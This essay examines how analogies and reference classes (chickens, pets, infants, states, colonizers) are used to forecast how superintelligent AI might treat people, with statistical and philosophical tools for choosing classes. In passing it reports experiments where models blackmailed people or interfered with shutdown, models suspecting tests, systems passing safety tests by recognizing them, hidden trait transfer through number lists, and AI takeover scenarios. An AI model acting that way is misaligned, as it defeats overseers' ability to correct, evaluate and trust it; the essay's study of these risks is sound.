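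Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally appeared only when the two models shared the same starting network. A model can therefore have a preference that is familiar in people, such as liking owls, but acquire it in a way that human experience would never lead us to check.

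Models' motives could also change as training does. Developers now give models a lot of practice on tasks that a program marks, such as coding problems. If that part of training keeps growing, what models learned from human writing could become a poorer guide to their motives.

In 2018 Pinker could write that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Since then, models in the experiments have resorted to blackmail or interfered with a shutdown. As he would have predicted, they don't appear to have wanted to dominate anyone, but they still acted against people's wishes.

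### Reasoning about an unfamiliar mind

Richard Ngo concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, but he finds it very unclear how anyone could reason about generally intelligent systems without it, since humans are the only example we have. Saying that a system "wants" something also describes it as we describe people, and Gallow asks why a system that plays chess, writes emails and directs air traffic would have to want anything at all. Engineers could describe a thermostat without such words, but it is much harder to predict what an agent will do over the next month without asking what it is trying to achieve.

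In *Gentleness and the Artificial Other* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks how people should approach a mind they don't yet understand. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and spoke to them as friends. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard. Werner Herzog, who made a film from Treadwell's recordings, thought the bears' faces showed only indifference and a half-bored interest in food, not kinship.

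Carlsmith accepts the warning, but he thinks Treadwell's mistake was assuming that the bears would return his gentleness, not the gentleness itself. An AI system could be as dangerous as a bear and also have interests that matter, and people may have to deal with it before they know whether either is true. Carlsmith also describes a diver who held still while a wild octopus reached an arm toward him to touch him. The diver didn't know what the octopus wanted, and he let it decide how close to come.

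## The charge that the animal comparison is cherry-picked

The stories of Treadwell's bears and the diver's octopus give opposite impressions of what happens when someone approaches a wild animal, and a writer can pick whichever suits his argument. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, complained that people who worry about AI choose their analogies this way.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

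One of Barnett's examples came from a podcast on which Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when small, but it could tear your face off as an adult however well you treated it. Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have fitted equally well, and suspected that the retriever would have undermined her case. He agreed that the chimpanzee shows an AI could turn on the people who raised it, but he saw no reason to prefer it to the retriever as evidence that an AI probably would.

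Barnett also thought people found flaws more readily in comparisons they disliked, such as the one between AI and Google Maps, than in their own. He argued that anyone who wants a base rate has to search for every relevant case, including those that don't fit their conclusion. That requirement also applies to forecasts based only on how people treat farm animals. He would prefer people to rely much less on analogies and argue from detailed models of AI instead.

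Some readers defended the chimpanzee example as a narrow reply to the common assumption that an AI will turn out well if its developers treat it well. In 2009 a chimpanzee named Travis, who had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy, attacked his owner's friend and tore off much of her face. One such case shows that a good upbringing doesn't guarantee a safe adult. These readers saw no use in asking whether AI is more like a chimpanzee or a retriever overall, since it resembles each in some ways. That is a fair defence of the speaker, but listeners may still come away expecting AI to attack people.

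Another reader suggested pairing each analogy with an opposed one and explaining which is closer. This works well for the two pets. Both can grow up in human homes, so upbringing does not explain why one is so much more dangerous. People bred the retriever's ancestors for tameness, whereas the chimpanzee's ancestors were wild. Which pet an AI system more closely resembles then depends on whether training shapes the system as deeply as breeding shaped the dog, or only teaches it manners, as Travis's owner taught him.

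Readers also questioned Barnett's alternative. He expected AI systems to join society gradually, as assistants and friends that share human concepts because they learned from human writing, and he thought this followed simply from current trends. But anyone who extends current trends this way assumes that systems far more capable than people will resemble today's chatbots, which is also a choice of comparison. One reader thought this choice was especially likely to make people overconfident, because chatbots are familiar. Someone who compares AI to aliens, the reader argued, at least admits not knowing what it will do. Barnett answered that the word "alien" makes people picture Hollywood invaders.

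Today's AI systems have a better claim to be the reference class than aliens or chimpanzees, since future systems will probably descend from them. But no current system has had power over humanity, so their behaviour is better evidence of what future systems will be like than of how those systems would treat people they no longer needed.

### Reference class tennis

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar argument on a futurist mailing list nearly twenty years earlier. In the exchange, titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky said there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. The method needs past cases that are almost like repeated rolls of the same die, and he thought AI had none. He added that analogies don't qualify and that people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

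Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't require such similar cases. He then proposed putting Yudkowsky's own claim in the class of predictions that an event would be unlike anything before. Many such predictions have failed, so the class would count against Yudkowsky's claim.

This kind of exchange can continue indefinitely. A contributor to the website LessWrong grouped the expectation that AI will transform the world with other beliefs in a coming new world, and said that none of those beliefs had come true. Someone who expects a transformation can answer by comparing AI to the arrival of farming and industry, both of which eventually sped up economic growth.

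In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how advanced aliens would treat humans, a question very close to the one about AI. Hanson thought the obvious guide was earlier contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why the obvious guide wasn't the trend in those contacts, which he said had grown more peaceful as the parties' technology advanced. Extending that trend predicts extremely peaceful aliens. He also suggested that because most stars appear untouched, any aliens nearby must be environmentalists. He made these forecasts to show that people make “a selective search for a reference class” that supports what they already believe, not because he was defending either one.

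His post was aimed at people who name a class and then refuse to discuss anything else, which he thought made sense only where the evidence had already settled the matter. Elsewhere he wrote that the outside view works when a forecaster has a dozen examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another. Christmas shopping meets this condition. In a 2002 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, people who described their shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, and they would probably have made better forecasts by looking at previous Christmases.

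It is less clear whether the precedents for AI meet the condition. In a chicken shed, a nursery and a colony, the stronger party is human, and an AI system would not be. These cases differ so much from each other that a superintelligent system might still seem to fit among them. But even if it does, the class includes everything from devotion to extermination, so it rules out very little.

Yudkowsky's condition may be too strict. One critic pointed out that people going into a recession often think it will be the worst ever, and argued that they would do better to look at earlier recessions, even though these had different causes. Yudkowsky answered that forecasters who relied on precedent would have missed nuclear weapons and the internet. Both sides chose examples that favoured their own method, so the argument about how to choose reference classes had the same problem of selective examples.

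### Disagreement over the term "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors as precedents, wants people to stop using the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, distrusting ideas that sound weird, and plain intuition. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. Studies of forecasting have given reference classes some credibility, and he thinks the shared name makes other methods seem credible without similar evidence.

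He wants people to say which method they are using. By his definitions, an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, because it can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. Most of what people say about AI and animals is analogy in this sense. A critical review of his post defended the old term as a useful reminder to look beyond the details of a case, and recommended that people ask one another what they mean by it. Either policy would prevent someone from presenting a comparison with chickens as if forecasting research backed it.

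One of Kokotajlo's critics also used that research to answer the complaint about tennis. In tournaments organized by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers forecast events such as elections and coups. A forecaster could place any of these events in many different classes and had no rule for choosing among them. Yet Tetlock found that the best forecasters typically started from a base rate and adjusted it. Kokotajlo agreed with this point. The method can still be useful when there are many classes to choose from.

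The finding may not apply well to AI. Most tournament questions resolved within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their scores which kinds of reference class worked. Forecasters have never had such feedback on predictions about how a superintelligence treats people.

### Two selections with opposite results

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the economist James Miller describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases in which he thinks a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. To illustrate the danger of a stronger party taking over, he cites Aboriginal Australians, the Aztecs, the Norman conquest of England and the East India Company, among others. His later examples include cancer, which diverts the body's blood supply to itself, and the Franciscan order, which began with a vow of poverty but then acquired property.

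Miller says he aims to show that worries about superintelligence follow existing patterns, and for this he can choose whichever cases he likes. But he goes further in his conclusion, writing that people are putting themselves into “roles that history has already shown to be fatally exposed”. To know how dangerous a role is, we also need to count the people who occupied it and came to no harm, and Miller set out to collect only harmful cases. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* similarly warns that vivid stories convey a risk well but are usually too specific to be probable.

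Invasive species show how much the missing cases can matter. Miller mentions the rabbits that overran Australia and the brown tree snakes of Guam, but a forecaster would learn more from how often established species become pests or spread widely. In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter estimated that only about one in ten foreign species established in Britain became a pest. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer later found that about half of established vertebrates spread widely, so the danger from animals may be greater.

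Miller also includes Lee Kuan Yew, who outmanoeuvred his opponents so thoroughly that they remained marginal in Singapore for decades. Most Singaporeans became much richer under his government. The case is good evidence that a capable strategist can take control, but not that the people he controls will suffer.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum comes to the opposite conclusion, arguing that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People mostly swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to eradicate them, and ignore plankton. The author considers such outcomes so common that catastrophes make up a small or even negligible share of the total.

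That share is small largely because the sea contains so many species that people rarely deal with. Plankton do not seek power, so they are hardly an example of powerful agents with conflicting goals. People also rarely want anything from the places where these species live, whereas the argument about AI concerns a system that wants the land and energy people use. The essayist concedes that indifference has been terrible for many rainforest species. He also counts domestication as a tolerable outcome, citing Bengal cats, which no longer have to look for food. Broiler chickens would have made the same category look much worse.

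The essayist's second argument is that greater capability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with others as well as to destroy them, so we have no reason to expect a larger share of catastrophes from AI. The human record suggests otherwise. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, notes that species now go extinct at roughly 100 to 1,000 times the usual background rate. As people became more capable, they found new ways to protect animals, but overall they killed off species faster.

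### What an unselected list would take

Freitas-Groff has come closest to making such a list. He collects figures for newly intelligent species, known threats such as asteroids, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, faulty products and current AI systems. He answers the complaint about reference class tennis by saying that the collection at least shows which classes someone must rely on to get a high or low forecast. He finds that forecasters should worry more about AI the more weight they give to humanity's effect on other species. But the list omits parents and colonizers, and he says he has probably left out other classes too.

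An unselected list needs a rule for inclusion that someone fixes before looking at the outcomes. Freitas-Groff's figures show how much the extinction rate depends on that rule, since each calculation uses the same extinctions. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, so the rate is 50 per cent if humans are the only newly intelligent species. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven caused no extinctions. If all eight count as newly intelligent, the average is 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 per cent. With all 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.11 per cent.

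The list also needs a unit of counting, such as species, peoples or individuals, and a more exact scale for outcomes than "treated badly".

The hardest part is correcting for what people record. Historians write about conquests, but hardly anyone writes about Italy not invading San Marino, the tiny republic it surrounds. Suppose a list contains 60 relations that ended in disaster and 40 that didn't, and that historians recorded 90 per cent of the disasters but only 30 per cent of the quiet cases. There were 60 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 67 disasters and 40 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 133 quiet cases, so the true share of disasters is about 33 per cent rather than 60 per cent. In practice nobody knows the two recording rates. The bias can also run the other way, since a people who died out before anyone wrote about them may leave no record.

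One way to avoid cherry-picking is to start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as every inhabited island in the Pacific, and find out what happened on each. The count of mammal species lost since 1500 uses this method and gives a rate of about 1.5 per cent, far below the figure for large animals after humans first arrived.

### A dozen relations

Suppose we include any relation in which the stronger party had the means to kill most of the weaker party or to make most of it obey. This rule does not depend on how the relation turned out. It excludes plankton, which people could neither exterminate nor command, and the Neanderthals, because nobody knows whether modern humans had such power over them.

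The table applies the rule to twelve relations. For each, it gives rough judgments of whether the stronger party killed at least a tenth of the weaker one, by violence or by taking what it lived on, and whether the stronger party largely decided where or how the weaker one lived.

| Stronger and weaker party | Killed a tenth or more? | Decided where or how they lived? |
|---|---|---|
| People and farmed chickens | Yes | Yes |
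| People and pet dogs | No | Yes |
| People and wolves in the western United States, 1850–1950 | Yes | Yes |
| People and house sparrows | No | No |
| People and Virunga mountain gorillas, since 1981 | No | Yes |
| Parents and infants | No | Yes |
| The Norwegian state and its citizens, since 1945 | No | No |
| The Khmer Rouge and Cambodians, 1975–79 | Yes | Yes |
| British colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians | Yes | Yes |
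| British rulers and Indians, 1858–1947 | No | Yes |
| The United States and occupied Japan, 1945–52 | No | Yes |
| Italy and San Marino, since 1862 | No | No |

The choice of outcome makes a large difference. The stronger party killed a tenth or more of the weaker party in four of the twelve relations, but it decided how the weaker party lived in nine. Those nine include infants and the Japanese, who mostly did well.

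The choice of dates matters less. The Virunga gorillas fell from about 450 around 1960 to about 250 in 1981, as people hunted them and cleared their forest. Starting their entry in 1960 would change it to a "yes" and raise the share of mass killing to 42 per cent. The Indian entry is also disputable, because some historians attribute tens of millions of deaths from famine and disease to British rule.

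The unit of counting matters more. Chickens could stand for all farm animals, or pigs, cattle, sheep and turkeys could have their own rows. If we add those four rows, mass killing accounts for 8 out of 16, or 50 per cent. If we instead add rows for Monaco, Andorra, Liechtenstein and Vatican City alongside San Marino, it accounts for 4 out of 16, or 25 per cent. Both sets of additions satisfy the rule. If we count individuals rather than relations, chickens make up roughly nine-tenths of the total, and the other relations hardly affect the result.

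Changing the rule can change the share even more, or not at all. If the rule also admitted a thousand sea species that people ignore, the share would fall to 4 out of 1,012, or 0.4 per cent. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum reaches its conclusion in roughly this way. If the rule admitted only weaker parties that are less intelligent than the stronger one, the five kinds of animal and the infants would remain, and the share would be 2 out of 6, still 33 per cent.

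Thousands of relations satisfy the rule, so anyone who picks twelve can still bias the result. A fairer method would be for one person to list as many as possible, draw some at random, and have other people rate them without knowing the purpose. Even then, twelve would be too few, because four bad outcomes in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent.

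Barnett's charge therefore holds equally against anyone who presents the treatment of chickens, golden retrievers or plankton as the typical way the strong treat the weak.

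## What would justify preferring one reference class

Anyone who prefers one precedent for AI over the others needs a reason that someone who dislikes the conclusion it leads to could also accept. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have proposed general rules for choosing a reference class. Most of these rules work well for house prices or medical risks, where records are plentiful, but are hard to apply to AI.

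### The narrowest class with good records

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the reference class problem, advised forecasters to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule with the correction that a forecaster should narrow the class only by features that correlate with the outcome. Someone valuing a house should look at sales of houses in the same suburb with the same number of bedrooms. Also requiring the same street number would discard sales records without improving the estimate.

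The rule requires reliable statistics because small classes give imprecise estimates. If 18 of 20 cars on a surveillance video ran a red light, the best estimate of the chance that another car did too is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 per cent. Halving that range would take about four times as many cars.

For AI, the relevant features probably include being far more intelligent than the weaker party and having been created by it. No past relation has both. If a forecaster drops the creation requirement, he is left with humans and animals, and parents and infants. If he drops the difference in intelligence, he is left with states and corporations. Neither class contains the other, so he can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose between them.

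Venn's example of the consumptive Englishman raises the same difficulty. Franklin says that no one has solved the problem of combining conflicting figures from overlapping classes, and that people may have to argue about which feature matters more to the outcome.

A forecaster could also choose a class mainly because it has good records. Officials count infant deaths far more carefully than most empires counted the deaths of their subjects, so the data on parents and infants would be more reliable. More birth records would make the forecaster more certain about infants, but they wouldn't show that infants are a good comparison for other weaker agents.

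### Features that caused the outcome

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good scientific analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The two cases must have observable similarities. In the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome. And no essential feature of the familiar case can be known to be missing from the new one. For example, physicists once worked out how heat spreads by treating it as a fluid. Hesse thought they had to give up the analogy once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

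Paul Bartha, another philosopher, loosened these requirements. On his account, someone who uses an analogy must state how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the familiar case, whether by cause, statistics or mathematical proof. The new case must also not differ in a way that would break this connection.

Both philosophers deny that more similarities alone make an analogy stronger. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life too. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold makes life harder, so the warmer Mars was probably a better place for it.

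The British in India needed Indian labour, which gave them a reason not to exterminate the population. An AI system that needed no human labour would lack that reason, so this difference from the British would make it more dangerous.

Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate defending an analogy before a polite but moderately sceptical critic. Suppose the advocate says that AI will treat people as people treat pigs, because it will be cleverer than they are. The critic points out that dogs are about as clever as pigs, yet people treat them much better. The advocate replies that people wanted pork and the pigs could not stop them, and the critic answers that AI systems don't need food. The advocate then tries a more general claim, that the stronger party wanted something it could get by controlling the weaker one, and the weaker one could not prevent it. This could be true of AI, but only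 if an AI system wanted something from people. If it wanted only their land, frogs in a drained marsh would be a better comparison than pigs.

The other precedents also come out differently when one asks about causes:

- Parents care for infants because of feelings that evolved among relatives. AI systems have no relatives, so the comparison fails unless training gives them a substitute for those feelings.
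- Governments look after citizens partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The comparison is good only while AI systems need people too.
- Colonizers drove people off land that they wanted for themselves. An AI system could want land for power stations, and no known difference rules this out, although its motives might.
- Researchers don't agree on why the Neanderthals disappeared, so nobody can yet spell out the connection that Bartha asks for.

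These answers are more useful than an overall ranking of the precedents because we can use them to tell when each precedent would apply. But they depend heavily on how people describe the cause. "They wanted pork" and "they wanted something" are both true of farmers, and AI differs critically from farmers only on the narrower description. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* similarly objects that Bartha's criteria rely on ambiguous words such as "relevant" and "critical". Passing his test also shows only that an analogy is worth taking seriously, not how probable its conclusion is.

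### Facts about the subject

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *A Material Theory of Induction* he argues that there are no universal patterns of inductive inference, because each inference depends on facts specific to its domain. For example, in 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the advancing edge of the sunlight. He knew that the rising sun lights up mountain tops on earth before the valleys, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. Norton thinks this inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way in both places, and that Galileo did not also need a theory of analogy.

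To reason from chickens to people in this way, a forecaster needs a fact that covers both farmers and AI systems. One candidate is that agents with ambitious goals take what they want from anyone who can't stop them, unless they care about the victim or need its cooperation. This seems roughly true of humans, but the dispute is about whether it is true of AI systems.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, makes this objection in general terms. He agrees that no universal formula exists but points out that the fact connecting two cases is often what people are trying to find out when they reason by analogy, so they can't start from it. In *Material Theory Responses*, Norton maintains that whether the world is hospitable to a given inference is a factual matter. Even if he is right, people who don't yet know the fact still have to decide what to expect.

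*The Facts of the Matter* makes a different criticism. It argues that the main disputes about induction are over its proper standards and aims, and that material facts don't settle them. Two people could agree on everything about farms and nurseries and still disagree about AI, because one of them thinks a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm. Strictly, though, that gives them a reason to take different precautions but not to assign different probabilities.

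If Norton is right, a person who wants to know whether the treatment of chickens tells us anything about AI would do better to study AI systems than to look for more examples of farming.

### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

Courts often have to choose a reference class. Charles Shonubi was caught smuggling heroin through New York's Kennedy airport, and to sentence him, a judge had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport over the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but the estimate didn't use toll collectors as the reference class.

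Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too broad leaves out useful information about the case, but choosing one that is too narrow is what statisticians call overfitting, because chance has a large effect on its average. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The theory that the bus repeats these three times in order fits the record perfectly, but anyone who relied on it would probably miss the bus. The theory that it comes at about noon fits less closely but is much more useful.

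Cheng suggests that courts use the formulas with which statisticians compare models. A common one is the Akaike Information Criterion, which Stata's *IC note* defines as

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate from the data, and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better. A more detailed model usually has a higher L, which lowers the score, but each extra quantity adds 2 to it. An additional quantity is therefore worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

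Suppose a forecaster has records of 40 relations between a stronger and a weaker party, and the stronger party treated the weaker one badly in 20 of them. The stronger party needed the weaker one's labour in half of the 40 cases. It behaved badly in 5 of the 20 cases where it needed the labour and in 15 of the 20 where it didn't. The forecaster could use one rate for all the cases, separate them by need, or separate them by both need and whether the relation began in an even-numbered year.

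| Grouping | Rates of bad treatment | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 50% | 1 | −27.7 | 57.5 |
| By need | 25%, 75% | 2 | −22.5 | 49.0 |
| By need and year | 20%, 30%, 70%, 80% | 4 | −22.2 | 52.5 |

The grouping by need has the best score. Adding the year improves the fit slightly, as almost any extra detail would, but not enough to justify two more rates. If the forecaster expected AI to need no human labour, he would use the 75 per cent rate.

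Nobody has such a table of real cases, and the method has other problems. Cheng points out that it only ranks the classes people propose and cannot find the best one. That is usually enough for a court, where each side proposes a class and the jury picks the better one, but the best class proposed for AI could still be a very bad guide. Norton explains that the derivation of AIC also assumes that the data set is large and that the truth lies within the model being tested.

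According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, formulas like AIC can't correct for overfitting when people design a model after looking at the data, or when they include too many models without good reason. Both problems are hard to avoid here. Everyone who proposes a way of grouping the precedents already knows what happened to chickens and the Aztecs.

Finally, a good AIC score suggests that a model would predict more data from the same source. In all 40 relations the stronger party would be human or made up of humans, so the grouping with the best score might predict a 41st human relation well and still be wrong about AI.

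### Many predictions and one

Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert (2025) show how helpful data can be in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They consider a hospital with two statistical models that predict which patients will soon have to return. Both models look equally good, but they make very different predictions for many patients.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models disagree about a group of 1,000 patients. One puts their average chance of returning at 30 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. The hospital finds that 250 came back, so it corrects the model that predicted 10 per cent, which was badly wrong about this group. It then looks for another group on which the models disagree, since at least one model must be wrong about any such group. Each correction makes a model more accurate, and after a limited number of corrections the two rarely disagree by much.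 In one of Roth and Tolbert's illustrations, about 34,000 records are enough for the models to agree to within five percentage points on 95 per cent of patients.

A single patient either comes back or she doesn't, and neither result shows whether her chance was 10 or 30 per cent. Humanity's first encounter with superintelligent AI would also give people only one outcome, and if it was bad enough, nobody would be left to improve the forecast.

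The method could still help with smaller questions about AI. Developers run their systems millions of times, so they can test rival predictions about how often a system will cheat on a coding task and correct the worse one. But a forecaster with even a very accurate model of cheating would still have to guess how the system would behave with power over people.

### Five relations and six conditions

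Hesse, Bartha and Franklin all require a forecaster to know which features of a case matter. The table lists six conditions that seem to have affected how stronger parties treated weaker ones. The entries are rough because each relation covers many different cases. The last two rows describe AI that still needs human labour and AI that doesn't.

| Relation | Capability gap | Dependence on the weaker party | Source of motives | Power to resist or leave | Rivalry among the strong | Ability to bargain |
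|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and animals | Very large, including in intelligence | High for livestock, low for most wild animals | Evolution and culture | Very little | Common, but seldom helps animals | Almost none |
| Parents and infants | Very large, but temporary | Low | Evolution and culture | None | Little | Almost none |
| States and citizens | Large in force and organization, not in intelligence | High so far | Evolution, culture and law | Some, mostly by acting together | High between states | Yes |
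| Colonizers and colonized | Often large in technology and organization, not in intelligence | High in India, low in Tasmania | Evolution and culture | Some | High | Yes, though colonizers often broke agreements |
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | Unknown | Probably low | Evolution and culture | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI that needs human labour | Large, including in intelligence | High | Training | Some, since people could stop work | Unknown | Yes |
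| AI that does not | Very large, including in intelligence | Low | Training | Very little | Unknown | Yes, but with little to offer |

Suppose a forecaster scores each of the five past relations for how badly the weaker party fared, and tries to explain the scores by giving each of the six conditions a fixed effect. He has to estimate the six effects and the harm he would expect if none of the conditions applied, which is seven unknowns from only five scores. If any set of effects fits the scores, infinitely many others fit them equally well.

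Norton describes the same difficulty with curves. The data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the line y = x, but also on the curves y = x³ − 3x² + 3x and y = 4x³ − 12x² + 9x. At x = 3, the three equations give 3, 9 and 27 respectively.

Intelligence and bargaining cause a problem of this kind for AI. Animals and infants are far less intelligent than the people who control them and can't negotiate with them, while citizens and colonized peoples are as intelligent as their rulers and can negotiate. Suppose one forecaster thinks a large gap in intelligence adds four points of harm on a ten-point scale and bargaining makes no difference. Another thinks being unable to bargain adds the four points and the gap makes no difference. They agree about all four relations, and the Neanderthals can't settle the matter because nobody knows either value for them. But AI systems would be much more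 intelligent than people and could also negotiate with them, so the first forecaster expects four points more harm from AI than the second.

A forecaster could partly address this by splitting the animals into pigs, dogs and sparrows, and the states into Norway and Cambodia, until he had more cases than conditions. But conditions may matter in combination. A large capability gap might do little harm while the stronger party needs the weaker one's willing help, and a great deal once it doesn't. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and history has no examples of many of them.

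More cases of this sort would not show how much the source of motives affects the outcome, because that source has not varied across past relations. In all of them, motives came from evolution and culture, whereas an AI's come from training. The source might account for most of the cruelty, most of the kindness, or both. A forecaster who applies the record to AI either assumes that this difference doesn't matter much or has some other reason to think he knows whether it makes AI kinder or crueler.

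### Averaging the precedents

A forecaster who can't choose one class might give each a weight and take the average:

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the rate of terrible treatment in class i, wᵢ is the weight the forecaster gives that class, and the weights add up to 1. P is his estimate of the chance that AI systems would treat people terribly once they had control.

The next table uses invented weights and rates, with the rates in the column headings. One row weights the classes equally. Each of the others assumes that AI needs human labour, that it doesn't, or that developers succeed in making it care about people, and gives most weight to the relation that seems closest in that case.

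| Weights | Animals (80%) | Infants (5%) | Citizens (20%) | Colonized (60%) | Neanderthals (50%) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 43% |
| AI needs labour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 35.5% |
| AI needs no labour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 59.5% |
| AI cares about people | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24% |

The rates are the same in every row, so the weights alone move the answer from 24 to 59.5 per cent. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get close to it by adjusting the weights, which would be harder to notice than leaving out a class.

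No choice of weights can give an answer below 5 per cent or above 80 per cent, because an average always lies between its lowest and highest values. That limit depends only on which classes are listed, not on any facts about AI. The true chance could be 1 per cent or 99 per cent, just as Madeira could harm all or none of Venn's consumptive Englishmen, whatever the figures in the two tables.

One way round this is to include the possibility that none of the precedents is a good guide. Suppose the forecaster gives that possibility a weight of 0.3 and divides the remaining 0.7 equally among the five classes. The precedents then contribute 0.7 × 43, or about 30 percentage points, to his estimate. The remaining 0.3 contributes anything from 0 to 30 points, depending on what he thinks would happen in a case unlike any of the precedents. His estimate could therefore be anywhere from about 30 to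 60 per cent, and the precedents can't narrow that range.

Whether a weighted average is justified also depends on what the weights mean. If the forecaster believes that exactly one of the classes gives the right chance for AI, and each weight is his probability that it is the one, then the average is correct by the ordinary rules of probability. An average is much harder to justify if, as many people think, AI would resemble animals' masters in some ways and a parent or a state in others. Devanesan makes a similar point about a patient who takes two drugs. Doctors may know what each drug does by itself, but together the two could reinforce each other, cancel out or do harm, and doctors can't work out which will happen by averaging the separate effects.

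Franklin also thinks that when reference classes disagree sharply, any combination of their estimates is unreliable, even if it happens to be correct. An average of 43 per cent is still useful for showing someone who is certain of doom, or of safety, how much their view depends on one comparison, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement.

### When evidence about AI should replace the base rate

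Devanesan holds that it is rational to use the rate in a class when that is all we know about a case. Once we know more, our degree of belief should reflect all of it. A doctor might start with a 3 per cent risk of a heart attack for a typical patient, but she would be foolish to keep that figure after a scan showed a badly blocked artery.

Probability theory gives a rule for how far evidence should move an estimate. We express the chance of bad treatment as odds, so that 80 per cent becomes 4 to 1, and multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the AI system were going to treat people badly, divided by its probability if the system were going to treat them well.

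Suppose one person starts from the invented rate for animals, 80 per cent, and another from the rate for infants, 5 per cent. Researchers then find evidence that is 100 times as likely in a system that would treat people well as in one that wouldn't. The first person's odds of bad treatment fall from 4:1 to 4:100, or just under 4 per cent. The second person's fall from 1:19 to 1:1,900, or about 0.05 per cent. They began 75 percentage points apart and are now less than 4 apart, so their choice of reference class hardly matters. If the evidence were only twice as likely in a good system, they would end up at 67 and 2.6 per cent, and the choice would still matter a lot.

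Evidence therefore displaces a base rate only when good and bad systems would produce it at very different rates. Politeness in conversation is weak evidence because both kinds of system have a reason to be polite. A large amount of weak evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. If a good system passes 99 per cent of safety tests and a bad one passes 90 per cent, each pass favours the good system by a ratio of 1.1. If the tests were independent, 100 passes would favour it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. But suppose each system passes either all of the tests or none, and the chance of passing them all is 99 per cent for a good system and 90 per cent for a bad one. A bad system might pass them all, for example, because it can recognize every test. Then 100 passes favour the good system by only 1.1, the same as one pass.

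The experiments in which models blackmailed people or interfered with a shutdown are direct evidence about AI. They count against the claim that trained systems never protect themselves or finish a task against people's wishes. They are much weaker evidence about what a system with lasting power would do, because the situations were artificial and the models sometimes wrote that they suspected a test. Later systems may also be trained differently, so developers can't assume that findings about one system hold for its successors.

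The biggest gap is in the bottom row of the table of conditions. Every AI system so far has depended on people to build and run its hardware, so even a perfect record of good behaviour would not show what happens when that dependence ends.

Researchers could study part of this question directly by putting an AI system in charge of a simulated company, letting it automate the work, and seeing how it treats the staff once it no longer needs them. By changing one condition at a time, they could learn whether the system's behaviour depends on need, on rivals or on the staff's ability to bargain, which history can't separate. They could also change how they train the system, which would vary the one column that is the same for every past relation. To know whether the results would carry over to real power, they would need either to confirm that the system had not recognized the simulation or to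 read its motives from the network itself, and they can't yet do either reliably.
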